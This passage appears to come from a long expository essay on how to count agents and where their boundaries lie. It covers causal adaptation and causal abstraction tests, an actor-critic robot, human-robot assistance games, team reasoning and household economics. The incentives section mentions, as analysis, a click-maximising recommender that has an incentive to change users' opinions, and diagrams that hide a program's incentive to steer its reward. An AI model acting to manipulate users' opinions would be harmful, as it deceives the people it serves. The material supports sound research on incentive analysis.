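When two agents share a utility, this last assumption fails and the colouring merges them. The count can also be too low when an agent affects its own utility only by influencing someone else's policy. Kenton and colleagues describe this case abstractly; a shopkeeper who prosecutes thieves is an example. Suppose that prosecuting a thief neither costs nor earns the shop money, but thieves who know about the policy steal less. With the thieves' policy held fixed, the shopkeeper gains nothing by prosecuting, so the algorithm finds only the thief. The abstract of the journal version, reprinted in Kenton et al., *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, adds to the original the qualification that the method works "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

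### Two agents in one program

Suppose an actor-critic program controls a robot that opens one of two doors. The left door leads to a blue room 25% of the time and the right door does so 75% of the time. Otherwise, each door leads to a red room. The robot earns a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in the blue room and 0.2 in the red room. The average reward is therefore 0.35 for the left door and 0.65 for the right door.

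Let A be the door that the actor chooses, S the room and R the reward. The critic produces Q, a list with a score for each door. The actor maximises Y, the score of the door it chose, and the critic maximises W, which is highest when that score matches the reward:

Y = Q(A)

W = −(R − Y)²

After training, the critic scores the doors at 0.35 and 0.65, and the actor chooses the right-hand door. If someone swaps where the doors lead and both parts keep learning, the scores swap and the actor switches to the left-hand door. To test for a direct effect, however, the algorithm holds every other mechanism fixed. With the critic's scores held at 0.35 and 0.65, the actor keeps choosing the right-hand door because it still has the higher score. So there is an arrow from the room's mechanism to the critic's policy, but none to the actor's.

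The only terminal arrows run from Y to the actor's policy and from W to the critic's. They form two separate clusters, so the algorithm returns two agents and includes the room and the reward in neither. One agent has decision A and utility Y, and the other has decision Q and utility W.

The result changes if the model includes only the door, the room and the reward. The experimenter can no longer hold the critic fixed, because the critic isn't in the model. When the doors swap, the critic relearns its scores and the actor switches doors. In this model, the choice of door responds directly to where the doors lead and which room gives the reward, so the algorithm returns one agent that maximises R.

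### A misleading diagram

The choice between these models affects what researchers conclude about a program's safety. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if the agent can influence its utility through that variable. In a diagram with a single decision, this incentive is possible exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through the variable to a utility. For instance, a system that recommends posts to maximise clicks may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to argue that a training method removes a program's incentive to control states and rewards at later steps.

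Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram of an actor-critic program leads to the wrong conclusion about the program's incentives. The diagram treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of the environment. Arrows run from the critic's scores only to Y and from there to W. Neither the room nor the reward lies on this path, so the criterion implies that the program has no incentive to influence either. Yet the program opens whichever door is more likely to bring a reward. Developers who wanted the robot to stay out of the blue room would wrongly conclude from this analysis that the program had no incentive to send it there.

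The actor's choice affects the room and the reward, and through them the critic's utility, but the actor's own utility is just the score the critic gives it. As Jørgensen and colleagues note, under the single-agent criterion, neither part has an incentive to influence the room. The program's influence on the reward comes from the two parts together, because the critic learns what the rooms are worth and the actor follows the critic's scores.

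In the simpler model with only the door, the room and the reward, the single-agent criterion gives the expected result, since the path to the reward runs through the room. The criterion doesn't apply to the correct two-agent diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that researchers need a notion of incentive that covers joint influence. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) also describes work on incentives as limited to one agent making one decision, and gives extending it as a goal.

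Christiano's diagram and this simpler model both contain exactly one agent, so counting agents does not show which is right. Kenton and colleagues derive a better check from another mistake. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a model of the user predicts, instead of actual clicks, and their diagram implied no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if the developers fit the model to past clicks, its predictions already reflect how posts change people's opinions, and the recommender's policy adapts to that. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can trust the graphical criterion only if decisions' policies are the only mechanisms that respond to other mechanisms. Christiano's diagram fails this check because it does not treat the actor's choice as a decision, although the actor's policy responds to the critic's.

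### When one agent is a faithful summary

Kenton and colleagues describe the one-agent model as accurate but don't prove it. Jørgensen and colleagues do, using causal abstraction. A causal abstraction is a simple model that can be used to correctly answer questions about a more detailed one, including what happens after an intervention.

Defining one takes three steps. Each variable in the simple model stands for one or more variables in the detailed model, and no detailed variable belongs to two simple ones. A value mapping τ translates the values of the detailed variables into values of the simple ones. An intervention mapping ω translates changes to the detailed mechanisms into changes to the simple ones. Let V be the detailed variables and V* the simple ones. The simple model is an abstraction if, for every intervention i that ω can translate,

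P(τ(V) after i) = P(V* after ω(i)).

In a causal abstraction, intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same outcome as simplifying first and then intervening on the simple model. Making no change also counts as an intervention, so their ordinary behaviour must match too. The abstraction is strong if every setting of the simple model's mechanisms corresponds to some change in the detailed model. A group passes the causal abstraction test if a single decision-maker represents it in such a model and plays a best response for some utility.

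For the robot, the simple model keeps the door, the room and the reward. Write s(a) for the chance that door a leads to the blue room, and b and r for the chances of a reward in the blue and red rooms. In the detailed model, the critic gives each door the score

Q(a) = s(a) × b + (1 − s(a)) × r,

and the actor opens the door with the higher score. In the simple model, one agent opens the door with the higher expected reward, which is also s(a) × b + (1 − s(a)) × r. The two models therefore choose the same door whatever the probabilities are, and the room and the reward follow in the same way. They also agree if an experimenter forces the robot to open a particular door. Since every mechanism that the simple model keeps has the same possible settings in both, the abstraction is strong, and its one agent plays a best response with the reward as its utility.

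The proof is short partly because it assumes that the critic scores both doors correctly whatever the actor does. Best response alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the actor always opens the left door, and the critic scores the left door at 0.35 and the right door at 0.10. The critic's expected error is as small as possible because the robot never opens the right door, and the actor's choice is the best one given the scores, so both play best responses. But an agent that maximises reward would open the right door. A program that occasionally tries every action during training would correct the wrong score, so the one-agent model accurately describes a program that explores enough but can fail for one that explores too little.

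The simple model is also faithful only for changes to the variables it keeps. If someone overwrites the critic's scores so that the left door gets 0.9, the robot opens the left door, but the simple model can't represent this change. Each count of agents is correct at its own level of detail, so someone who rearranges the building can treat the program as one agent, but someone who repairs or tampers with the program needs to know that it has two.

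Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their model leaves out the critic, one of the two agents, and does not combine the two agents' decisions as their model of a country's voters does. So the proof does not directly show that the critic is inside the single agent. The boundary should probably include the critic anyway, since the program could not adapt to a change in the building without it.

A test that allows groups to be agents might find agents everywhere, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove a result that partly prevents this. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two situations. If none of a group's parts ever changes its policy, the group is not a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction, as long as the simple model distinguishes everything that the group's decision depends on. A device that always opens for red light and never for orange shows why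 the last condition matters. If the simple model records both colours as "warm light", a change in the mix of red and orange looks like a change of policy, although the device still follows the same rule.

Beyond this, Jørgensen and colleagues put no general limits on how ω may translate interventions, and they think any limits should depend on the application. A group could therefore look like an agent mainly because of the translation chosen. This isn't a concern in the actor-critic case, because the translation leaves every setting it covers unchanged.

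### Frozen policies and their makers

Suppose the developers now end the training, freeze both the actor and the critic, and then swap where the doors lead. The robot keeps opening the right-hand door, so by the causal adaptation test, the frozen actor is not an agent, and neither is the frozen critic or the two together. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that a policy learned by reinforcement is generally not an agent, but the system that includes its training process is, because training in the changed building would have produced a different policy.

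Kenton and colleagues treat a thermostat the same way. If the heater started to cool the room, an existing thermostat would still turn it on whenever the room was cold. But designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They acknowledge that this may seem inconvenient, but consider it an important insight that simple agents often get their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

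It is hard to know how far back to go. The robot's training process is enough to adapt it to a change in the doors. But if the developers mistakenly reward the robot for entering the wrong room, training will only make it better at entering that room. The developers might notice and correct the reward, so a system that adapts to this kind of error has to include them. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, extended the idea to evolution in the comments on zac_kenton's summary of the paper, also titled *Discovering Agents* (2022). Humans would have evolved different spinal reflexes in a different environment, so Everitt regards a reflex as the result of "an agentic decision by evolution". On this view, almost anything shaped by design or natural selection belongs to some agent. Everitt therefore wants to distinguish "proper agents", such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without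 evolving again.

Setting a time limit on adaptation would make the boundary more definite. In *Agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues suggest studying interventions at different timescales. A person who feels cold puts on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve warmer fur. The frozen program fails if the robot has to adapt between one trial and the next, but the program together with its training process passes if there is enough time to retrain.

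Freezing a program's parameters does not always freeze its policy, though. The same post notes that language models can learn some things from their prompts. A language model that controlled the robot might switch doors without further training as soon as someone told it about the swap. It would then pass the test on its own, so the boundary would not need to include its maker.

### Does the count depend on the model?

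The same program has now counted as two agents, one agent and none, so one could object that the number describes the modeller's choices more than the program. Kenton and colleagues accept that the result depends on the chosen variables, as it did for the cane, and illustrate this with a thermometer. If a model includes the blueprint, the finished thermometer and whether its readings are correct, the blueprint is the decision and a correct reading is the utility. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, and if it leaves out the correctness of the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the utility.

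They reply that these results do not conflict, because the thermometer's mechanism is different in each model. When the model includes the blueprint, the mechanism is how a factory turns blueprints into thermometers. When it doesn't, the mechanism is which thermometer gets made, and that includes the designer's choice. All three models contain one agent, but in the actor-critic program even the number of agents changes. In the comments on the summary, Zachary Kenton expected that a coarser model would usually still show whether there is any agency, but not necessarily how many agents there are. But a model that contains only the mouse's choice has no agent, because the policy has nothing to respond to.

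Ryan Carey raised a more basic problem in the same comments. Someone has to say which variables are mechanisms before running the algorithms on a physical system, and Carey doubted that there was always a right answer. Everitt replied that repetition often provides one. An appendix to the paper shows this for a program that repeatedly chooses between options and receives rewards. The choice and the reward in each round are object-level variables, and the rules that carry over between rounds are mechanisms. Because the program learns from earlier rounds, changing the reward rule affects its later policy, which produces the arrow that the test requires.

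*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) raises the same objection, and two of its authors, MacDermott and Everitt, also worked on the original paper. It describes a mouse that sees where the cheese is before it moves. The causal structure is the same as in the original example, but nobody has labelled any variable as a mechanism, and the algorithm no longer finds an agent. The paper proposes a version of the prediction test that doesn't need these arbitrary labels. It measures how much better than random guessing we can predict the mouse's moves by assuming it wants the cheese. A mouse that heads for the cheese four times in five scores 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit (0.19 and 0.69 in the paper's natural logarithms). But the score depends on how the mouse behaves in the situations it actually meets. Kenton and colleagues' test also looks at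 changed situations, so it can better distinguish the mouse from the rock in the pipe.

The objection therefore shows that no single count of agents in the program holds under every description, but it does not show that a modeller can get whatever number they like. Once we have chosen the variables, labelled the mechanisms and decided whether learning continues, experiments determine the count, and they rule out the diagram in which only the critic is an agent. We can then use causal abstraction to check whether a simpler model with a different count is faithful to the detailed one. The actor, the critic and the whole program each pass the test in some model, but no single model contains all three, so the test never returns a count of three.

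### The other tests

Kenton and colleagues and Jørgensen and colleagues do not compare these counts with those of the other tests, but the definitions are easy to apply. For the prediction test, the result depends on what the observer records. In a building that never changes, the record of doors is "right, right, right", and a goal predicts it no better than a fixed rule does. If the building changes from time to time and the program relearns, the goal of earning reward predicts the doors well, and adding a critic does not improve the prediction. If the record also includes the critic's scores, to two decimal places, the goal of earning reward implies only which door has the higher score. That leaves about 5,000 possible pairs of scores, or 12 bits of uncertainty, for each new building. Treating the program as two agents, one of which aims at accurate scores, predicts the scores almost exactly.

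The actor passes the coherence test because it always prefers a higher score, and the critic passes because it always prefers a smaller error. The whole program also passes if the critic is accurate, since the program then always prefers the door with the higher expected reward. The Markov blanket again depends on which parts we put inside. With both policies fixed, the blanket of the actor's choice consists of the room, the actor's score Y and the critic's list of scores. If we put both the actor and the critic inside, the blanket is only the room and Y.

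| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Causal adaptation test, still learning | Around each part in the detailed model, around the whole program in the simple one | Two in the detailed model, one in the simple one |
| Causal adaptation test, frozen | Around the program and its training process | None without the training process |
| Causal abstraction test | Around the whole program, if the critic scores both doors correctly | One |
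| Prediction test | Around each part if the record includes the scores, around the whole program if it includes only the doors | Two or one |
| Coherence test | Around the actor, the critic or the whole program | Three candidates pass, two of them inside the third |
| Markov blanket | Wherever the chosen inside puts it | No number |

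## A human and a robot that share one goal

Unlike the actor and the critic, which have different goals within one program, a human and a household robot can have exactly the same goal, even though they have separate bodies and most people would count them as two agents. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues proposed in 2016 that developers should build robots this way. In their design, now usually called an assistance game, a human knows the goal, a robot infers it from what the human does, and both receive the same utility. The developers then don't have to write down everything the human wants.

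A small example shows how the tests treat such a pair. The human wants tea on half of all mornings and coffee on the other half. The human sets out a teapot or a coffee pot, and the robot sees the pot and brings tea or coffee. Both score 10 points if the robot brings the drink the human wanted, and 1 more point if the pot matched that drink.

### Why the colouring rule returns one agent

To apply the causal adaptation test, suppose the robot brings tea when it sees the teapot and coffee when it sees the coffee pot. An experimenter holds this rule fixed and reverses the scoring, so that points go to the drink and the pot that the human does not want. The human does better by setting out the other pot, so there is an arrow from the score's mechanism to the human's policy. If the experimenter holds the human's rule fixed instead, the robot does better by bringing the other drink, so there is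 also an arrow to the robot's policy. The robot never sees the human's preference on any morning, but it can learn how the scoring works over many mornings.

Both arrows are terminal. Nothing else in the model depends on the score, and neither policy would respond to the scoring if its own actions had no effects. Both arrows start from the same score, so they connect the pot, the drink and the score. The algorithm therefore gives all three the same colour and returns one agent that makes two decisions. In the version that Kenton and colleagues analyse, the human and the robot each make two decisions, and all four decisions get the same colour.

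Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect because they began with a game that has two agents by construction, and the algorithm should have recovered that game. Their proof of correctness doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that agents don't share a utility. They think the arrows are right and the colouring is wrong.

They give no separate argument that the pair is two agents, and the algorithm cannot settle the count because terminal arrows record only what each policy aims at. Two people who want the same thing produce the same terminal arrows as one person with two decisions to make, even if the two people constantly misunderstand each other.

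### Sufficient recall

Kenton and colleagues suggest a fix that uses the arrows between policies, which the colouring rule ignores. An arrow from one policy to another means the best choice of the second depends on the first. A game has sufficient recall if no agent has a loop of arrows among its own policies.

In the tea example, the two decisions depend on each other in a loop. What the robot should bring when it sees the teapot depends on when the human sets out the teapot, and which pot the human should set out depends on how the robot interprets it. A single agent that made both decisions would therefore lack sufficient recall, which would be a reason not to merge the human and the robot. If they are separate agents, each has only one policy, and one policy cannot form a loop. By contrast, someone who makes tea alone still knows what they want when they fetch the drink, so the best drink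 doesn't depend on their rule for choosing pots.

Kenton and colleagues mention this condition as a possible approach but do not work it out. It would give the expected answer for the tea example, but it seems to depend more on memory and information than on the number of agents. Otto, who relies on his notebook because of his Alzheimer's disease, might use abbreviations and later forget what they stood for. How he should read entries then depends on how he writes them, and how he should write them depends on how he will read them. Because of this loop, the morning Otto and the afternoon Otto would count as two agents. The condition can also count too few agents. If the human starts telling the robot each morning which drink to bring, the robot no longer has to interpret the pot, so the loop disappears and the human and the robot count as one agent again.

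### Two players and two ways to agree

Jørgensen and colleagues approach shared goals from the other side, by asking whether a one-agent model would give the right results. Two players each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff:

| | Player 2 chooses 0 | Player 2 chooses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose each player plays a best response to the other. Player 1 does best by matching player 2's choice, since a mismatch gets nothing, while matching gets 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. The same is true for player 2, so "both 0" and "both 1" are both stable. A single agent that controlled both choices would compare all four pairs and always take "both 1", because it is worth the most.

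Setting the payoffs to those in the table is one of the interventions the one-agent model has to handle correctly. With those payoffs, the two players have two possible outcomes but the single agent has only one, so the pair fails the causal abstraction test. Jørgensen and colleagues don't let the players randomise. If the players could, there would be a third stable outcome, in which each chooses 1 a third of the time and the average payoff is only two thirds.

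An experiment would show the difference. Suppose "both 0" has a payoff of 2 and "both 1" has a payoff of 1, and the players have settled on 0. The experimenter then swaps the two payoffs. A single agent would switch to 1, but two best-responding players may stay at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. The colouring rule would still count them as one agent, because both policies respond to the same payoffs.

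Jørgensen and colleagues do not discuss assistance games, but the tea example has the same structure. If the human sets out the pot that matches the preference and the robot reads it that way, they score 11 every morning. They could also settle on the reverse code, in which the teapot means coffee and the coffee pot means tea. The robot then still brings the right drink, but the pot is always wrong, so they score 10. If only the human abandons the reverse code, the human's average falls to 1, and if only the robot does, it falls to 0. Both codes are therefore stable, and the pair is not one agent under best response.

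Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that finding the best pair of policies in an assistance game reduces to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. So a one-agent model exists for a human and robot who follow those policies. Whether it describes a real human and robot depends on whether they reach the best pair of policies or get stuck with a worse one.

### First mover rationality

The result changes under what Jørgensen and colleagues call first mover rationality, in which a player works out how the others would respond to each option and takes the option with the best result. To do this, the player needs a belief about which parts of the situation are agents and what they want. In the coordination example, player 1 reasons that player 2 would match its choice, for a payoff of 1 if both choose 0 and 2 if both choose 1. Player 1 therefore chooses 1, and player 2 does the same by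 the same reasoning. "Both 1" is now the only outcome, as it is for the single agent, so Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that the pair can be viewed as one agent.

In the tea example, a human who moves first can score 11 points with the natural code, 10 with the reverse code, or an average of 5.5 by setting out the same pot every morning and leaving the robot to guess. A robot that moves first can score 11 or 10 with the same two codes, or 6 by always bringing the same drink. Both pick the natural code, so this pair also becomes one agent.

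With this reasoning, each player wrongly expects the other to follow, when both lead. The mistake does no harm here, since a follower would also choose 1. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve, the same reasoning would make both drive straight on and crash. First movers act as one agent in the shared-goal examples because their interests coincide.

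Even then, the players can match a single agent only if they share a rule for choosing among equally good outcomes. If "both 0" and "both 1" each gave a reward of 2, a first mover could aim for either, and the two players might aim for different ones. A single agent would not have this problem because it would control both choices.

### "What should we do?"

Game theorists call the coordination example Hi-Lo. The economist Michael Bacharach made it central to *Beyond Individual Choice*, published posthumously in 2006, because the standard theory can't explain why both players should choose 1, even though nearly everyone thinks they obviously should. A player who asks "what should I do?" can only answer "whatever the other player does", and the other player is in the same position. Making the players more generous doesn't help, since they already want the same thing.

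Bacharach's solution, which the economist Robert Sugden had also developed, is team reasoning. A team reasoner asks "what should we do?", ranks the four pairs of choices, finds that "both 1" is best, and does their part in it. In *Collective intentions and team agency* (2007), Natalie Gold and Sugden used team reasoning to explain what makes an intention collective. Two players who each choose 0 because they expect the other to choose 0 have intentions that fit together, and each may know the other's intention. Gold and Sugden argue that leading accounts would wrongly count these intentions as collective. On their view, an intention is collective when the players reach it by reasoning as a team.

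Team reasoners and first movers make the same choices in Hi-Lo but different ones in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. Whatever a first mover does, the other player's best response is to defect, so the first mover defects too. Team reasoners who aim for the highest total cooperate, because that gives them 6 together, compared with 5 if one defects and 2 if both do. They behave like one agent with that total as its utility, even though their individual payoffs conflict. So a shared payoff isn't necessary for two players to be one agent, and the pair stuck on 0 shows that it isn't enough either.

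A sceptic can explain the choice of 1 without assuming that the players reason as a team. If the other player chooses 1 with probability p, then choosing 1 is worth 2p and choosing 0 is worth 1 − p, so 1 is better whenever p is above one third. A player who has no idea what the other will do, and treats it as a coin toss, should therefore choose 1, and so should a player who expects the other to have worked this out. Cognitive hierarchy theory explains coordination in roughly this way: each player responds to an opponent who thinks less far ahead. This explanation is simpler, but it requires each player to underestimate the other, and it does not explain why two players who understand each other fully should choose 1.

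Bacharach's account of team reasoning allows for partners who may not take part. The team chooses the plan that works best given the chance that some members lapse. If each player has an even chance of forgetting the team and choosing 0 out of habit, the plan "both 1" yields 2 a quarter of the time, when neither lapses, and 1 a quarter of the time, when both do. Otherwise their choices don't match and they get nothing. That averages 0.75, whereas the plan "both 0" always yields 1. A team this unreliable should choose 0, so the choice of 0 alone doesn't show that there is no team.

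Since team reasoning and its rivals all predict that people will choose 1 in Hi-Lo, experimenters have turned to other games. In *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (2008), Andrew Colman, Briony Pulford and Jo Rose reported two experiments with games in which the team's best plan differed from the only stable outcome for individuals. Most participants preferred the team's plan. This counts against plain best response, though concern for the other player's payoff might produce some of the same choices. In *Explaining Focal Points* (2010), Nicholas Bardsley, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Sugden compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory, and they concluded that people reason differently in different contexts.

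If that is right, the same two people may be one agent in one game and two in the next. Bacharach thought that whether someone asks about "I" or "we" depends on how they frame the situation, a psychological fact that the payoffs don't determine. Any test that uses only goals and payoffs, such as the colouring rule, will therefore miss this difference in framing.

### Individual intentions without a collective one

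A pair can also lack an intention that both of its members have. *Hierarchical Agency* (Kulveit, 2024) called for a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents. A commenter on the post responded with a toy model in which a decision shows intent if it is the only best option under some belief and some utility. This uniqueness requirement rules out the trivial agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. To test a group, one treats its members' choices as a single decision.

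The example has two players, each of whom shows heads, shows tails or tosses a fair coin. If both toss, we can interpret player 1 as someone who wants the coins to match and believes that player 2 will anticipate any definite choice and show the opposite. Showing heads or tails would then never produce a match, while a toss would match half the time, so tossing is the only best option. We can interpret player 2 as someone who wants the coins to differ and fears that player 1 will copy any definite choice, so both players show intent.

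The pair does not pass. When both toss, the four possible results are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities. The pair could do at least as well by directly choosing the result with the highest utility, so no utility function makes "both toss" the only best option. If both had shown heads, the pair would have passed, because a utility function that values only two heads makes that choice the only best one.

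The individual intentions depend on a broad notion of belief that lets a player think the other's choice depends on their own. If player 1 thought that player 2 would do the same thing whatever player 1 did, tossing would be worth the average of heads and tails, and player 1 would fail the test for the same reason as the pair. The pair cannot hold such a belief because nothing outside it affects the result.

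This criterion is also easier to pass than the causal abstraction test. Players stuck on "both 0" in Hi-Lo pass it as a pair because some utility function ranks that outcome above all others, even if that function differs from their actual payoff. The commenter's model covers a single decision, while Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether the pair would keep pursuing the same payoff after the payoffs change.

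### The other tests

The prediction test is most informative when applied to the period when the robot is still learning the human's code. The robot sometimes brings the wrong drink, which a single agent that knew the human's preference would not do, so a two-agent model predicts the record better. After the human and robot settle on the natural code, the one-agent and two-agent models predict the same pots and drinks. If they settle on the reverse code instead, the two-agent model again predicts better, because a single agent that maximises the score would each morning choose a different pot from the one recorded.

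Once the human and the robot have settled on either code, both of them pass the coherence test, and so does the pair, because all three choose consistently. A Markov blanket can separate the human from the robot, because once we know which pot is on the table, knowing the human's preference doesn't help us predict which drink the robot will bring. Another blanket can enclose them both.

| Test | Where the agent ends | Number of agents |
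|---|---|---|
| Causal adaptation test, original colouring | Around the human and the robot together | One |
| Causal adaptation test with sufficient recall | Around each, as long as the robot has to infer the preference | Two |
| Causal abstraction test, best response | Around each | Two |
| Causal abstraction test, first mover rationality | Around the pair, if there is a single best outcome | One |
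| Prediction test | Around each while the robot is learning or if they use the reverse code; otherwise unclear | Two, or no clear answer |
| Coherence test | Around the human, the robot or the pair | Three candidates pass, two of them inside the third |
| Markov blanket | At the pot or around the pair | No number |

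## Adults within a household

In the tea example, we could watch the human and the robot separately. Household surveys rarely allow this, because they record what a family bought but usually not who wanted each thing or who made the decision. Economists can still estimate the number of decision-makers from purchases and prices alone, using a form of the coherence test, which looks for one consistent set of preferences.

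### What one consistent shopper does

When tobacco becomes more expensive, a household may buy less rice simply because it has less money left. Economists remove this effect by calculating a compensated price response, which is how purchases would change if the household also received just enough extra money to afford what it bought before. The Slutsky matrix is a table of these responses, with a row for each good whose purchases change and a column for each good whose price changes. If q_i is the quantity of good i, p_j the price of good j and m total spending, each entry is

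S_ij = ∂q_i/∂p_j + q_j × ∂q_i/∂m.

The first term is the response without compensation, and the second is the effect of the extra money.

For a single consistent shopper, this matrix is symmetric. An extra penny on the price of tobacco changes purchases of rice by as much as an extra penny on rice changes purchases of tobacco. Suppose both prices rise by a penny, and the shopper gets just enough money to stay as well off as before. If rice goes up first, the shopper needs a penny for each unit of rice, and then a penny for each unit of tobacco they buy now that rice costs more. If tobacco goes up first, they need a penny for each unit of tobacco, and then a penny for each unit of rice they buy now that tobacco costs more. Both orders end at the same prices and the same level of satisfaction, so the total compensation must be the same, which is possible only if each price has the same effect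 on purchases of the other good.

### Two shoppers with one budget

Suppose a couple spends £800 a month on rice, tobacco and cloth, which all cost £1 a unit, and each spouse controls half the money. Both spend 50% of their half on rice. The wife spends 10% of hers on tobacco and 40% on cloth, while the husband spends 40% on tobacco and 10% on cloth. Together they buy 400 units of rice and 200 each of tobacco and cloth. If the price of rice rises 1%, they need £4 in compensation to afford the same goods, and they spend £1 of it on an extra unit of tobacco. If the price of tobacco rises 1% instead, they need £2, and they spend £1 of it on an extra unit of rice. These two responses are equal, so the household behaves like a single consistent shopper as long as the money stays evenly split.

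But prices can also change how much say each person has. Hotz, Peet and Thomas (2010), in *Decision-making by households*, describe a farm household whose members each grow a different crop. When the price of one crop rises, the person who grows it could do better outside the household, so that person's wishes carry more weight within it. Suppose the wife grows the rice, and her share of the budget rises by one percentage point whenever rice becomes 1% dearer relative to cloth. A 1% rise in the price of rice then moves £8 from the husband to the wife. She spends 80p of it on tobacco, where he would have spent £3.20, and the £2.40 difference goes on cloth. The compensated responses are now:

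| Purchases of | Rice 1% dearer | Tobacco 1% dearer | Cloth 1% dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice | −2.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Tobacco | −1.4 | −1.5 | +2.9 |
| Cloth | +3.4 | +0.5 | −3.9 |

A higher tobacco price still increases rice purchases by one unit, but a higher rice price now reduces tobacco purchases by 1.4 units. When each unit of a firm maximises profit, their combined choices match those of a single consistent chooser. This may not be true of two shoppers with different tastes, even if each chooses consistently.

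### From asymmetry to a count

The asymmetry in this table comes from price changes that shift money between the spouses. Whichever price causes the shift, the household exchanges some amount of tobacco for the same amount of cloth. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns needed to build its columns, so the part of the table that comes from these shifts has rank one.

Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, generalised this to any household that reaches efficient outcomes, meaning that no member could be better off without making another worse off. Such a household acts as if it maximised a weighted sum of its members' utilities, with weights that can depend on prices and income. Because the weights sum to one, only k of them can vary independently in a household of k + 1 members. Browning and Chiappori showed that the Slutsky matrix then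 has the form

S = Σ + R,

where Σ is symmetric and R has rank at most k. We cannot observe Σ and R separately, but subtracting the transpose of S (the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped) cancels Σ:

M = S − Sᵀ = R − Rᵀ.

The rank of M is at most 2k, so an efficient household has at least rank(M)/2 + 1 decision-makers. The rank is always even, because each entry of M is the negative of its mirror image across the diagonal. For the couple above, every off-diagonal entry of M is 2.4 or −2.4, and the rank is 2.

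The number of goods limits how many decision-makers this method can detect. Because purchases have to add up to the budget, and doubling all prices along with the budget should not change what is bought, the rank of M is always below the number of goods. With three or four goods, the rank can therefore be only 0 or 2, so any set of purchases is compatible with two decision-makers.

| Decision-makers | Highest rank of R | Highest rank of M | Fewest goods that could show there are more |
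|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

Pierre-André Chiappori and Ivar Ekeland later proved a converse. If the matrix has this form, then under fairly mild conditions some efficient household with k + 1 members could have made the purchases, at least for small changes in prices. But an observer cannot tell from the purchases what those members want. Browning, Chiappori and Weiss (2010), in *The Economics of the Family*, note that the same purchases could come from a household that shares everything or one that shares nothing.

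### Couples and single people

Browning and Chiappori tried the method on Canadian surveys of household spending. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. They did not reject the weaker condition for an efficient couple, that M has rank at most 2. The method therefore counted one decision-maker in one-person households and at least two in couples.

The single people serve as a check on the method. Economists usually estimate the Slutsky matrix by assuming a formula for how spending depends on prices and income. Gunsilius and Sithole (2026) point out in *Nonparametric Testability of Slutsky Symmetry* that tests based on such a formula cannot distinguish a real failure of symmetry from a wrong formula. If the formula were badly wrong for everyone, the single people would probably have failed the test too.

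This check is less reassuring if people in couples have different preferences from single people, since a formula might then suit one group and not the other. In *It's complicated*, Hubner (2026) tested for such a difference with Dutch, Russian and Spanish data. Hubner grouped each couple with a single man and a single woman, and tested whether the couple's purchases could be an efficient compromise if the spouses had the single people's preferences. In all three countries, no mixture of groups that passed could produce the purchases of the whole population, so Hubner rejected the assumption that single people and people in couples have the same preferences. The data do not follow people into or out of relationships, so part of the difference may lie in who finds a partner.

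Gunsilius and Sithole offer a test that does not need the formula. They derive a condition that the spread of purchases across households must satisfy if every household's matrix is symmetric, even when households have very different tastes. Other researchers had conjectured that no such test was possible. The condition could provide better evidence that couples are not single choosers, but it concerns only symmetry, so it cannot show how many choosers there are.

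### Households in Central Java

Hotz and colleagues applied the method to about 4,500 households in the Purworejo district of Central Java. Interviewers first visited in 2002, returned every four months for nearly three years and then came less often. The analysis uses data up to 2007 and covers ten groups of goods, five of them food, with local prices for each.

Hotz and colleagues first rejected symmetry for households with several adults, but for those with one adult they could reject it only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. This resembles the Canadian result. But when they split the households with several adults into three groups and re-estimated, they rejected symmetry for single adults too, though less strongly than for the others. Under a stricter cutoff that accounts for sample size, they could not reject symmetry for any group.

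They then used three tests of whether M has rank at most 2, as it would with one or two efficient decision-makers. The first is Browning and Chiappori's own. The other two use the fact that a matrix's rank equals its number of non-zero singular values. Both check whether the third-largest singular value is distinguishable from zero, but they set the cutoff differently.

| Household | Browning and Chiappori's test | First singular value test | Second singular value test |
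|---|---|---|---|
| One adult | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Two adults | Rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |
| Two adults and others under 15 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Three or more adults | Not rejected | Rejected | Not rejected |

The three tests agree only on households with two adults and children. The first singular value test's results are hard to believe because it also rejects a rank of 4 for every group, which would mean at least four decision-makers even in homes with one adult. Hotz and colleagues warn that both singular value tests may reject too often or too rarely.

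In the last row, which covers households with at least three adults, two of the three tests are consistent with no more than two decision-makers. Hotz and colleagues take this as a sign that authority becomes concentrated in large households, and report that an earlier study by Marcos Rangel reached a similar conclusion. The evidence is only suggestive, since a test may also fail to reject that limit because the estimates are imprecise.

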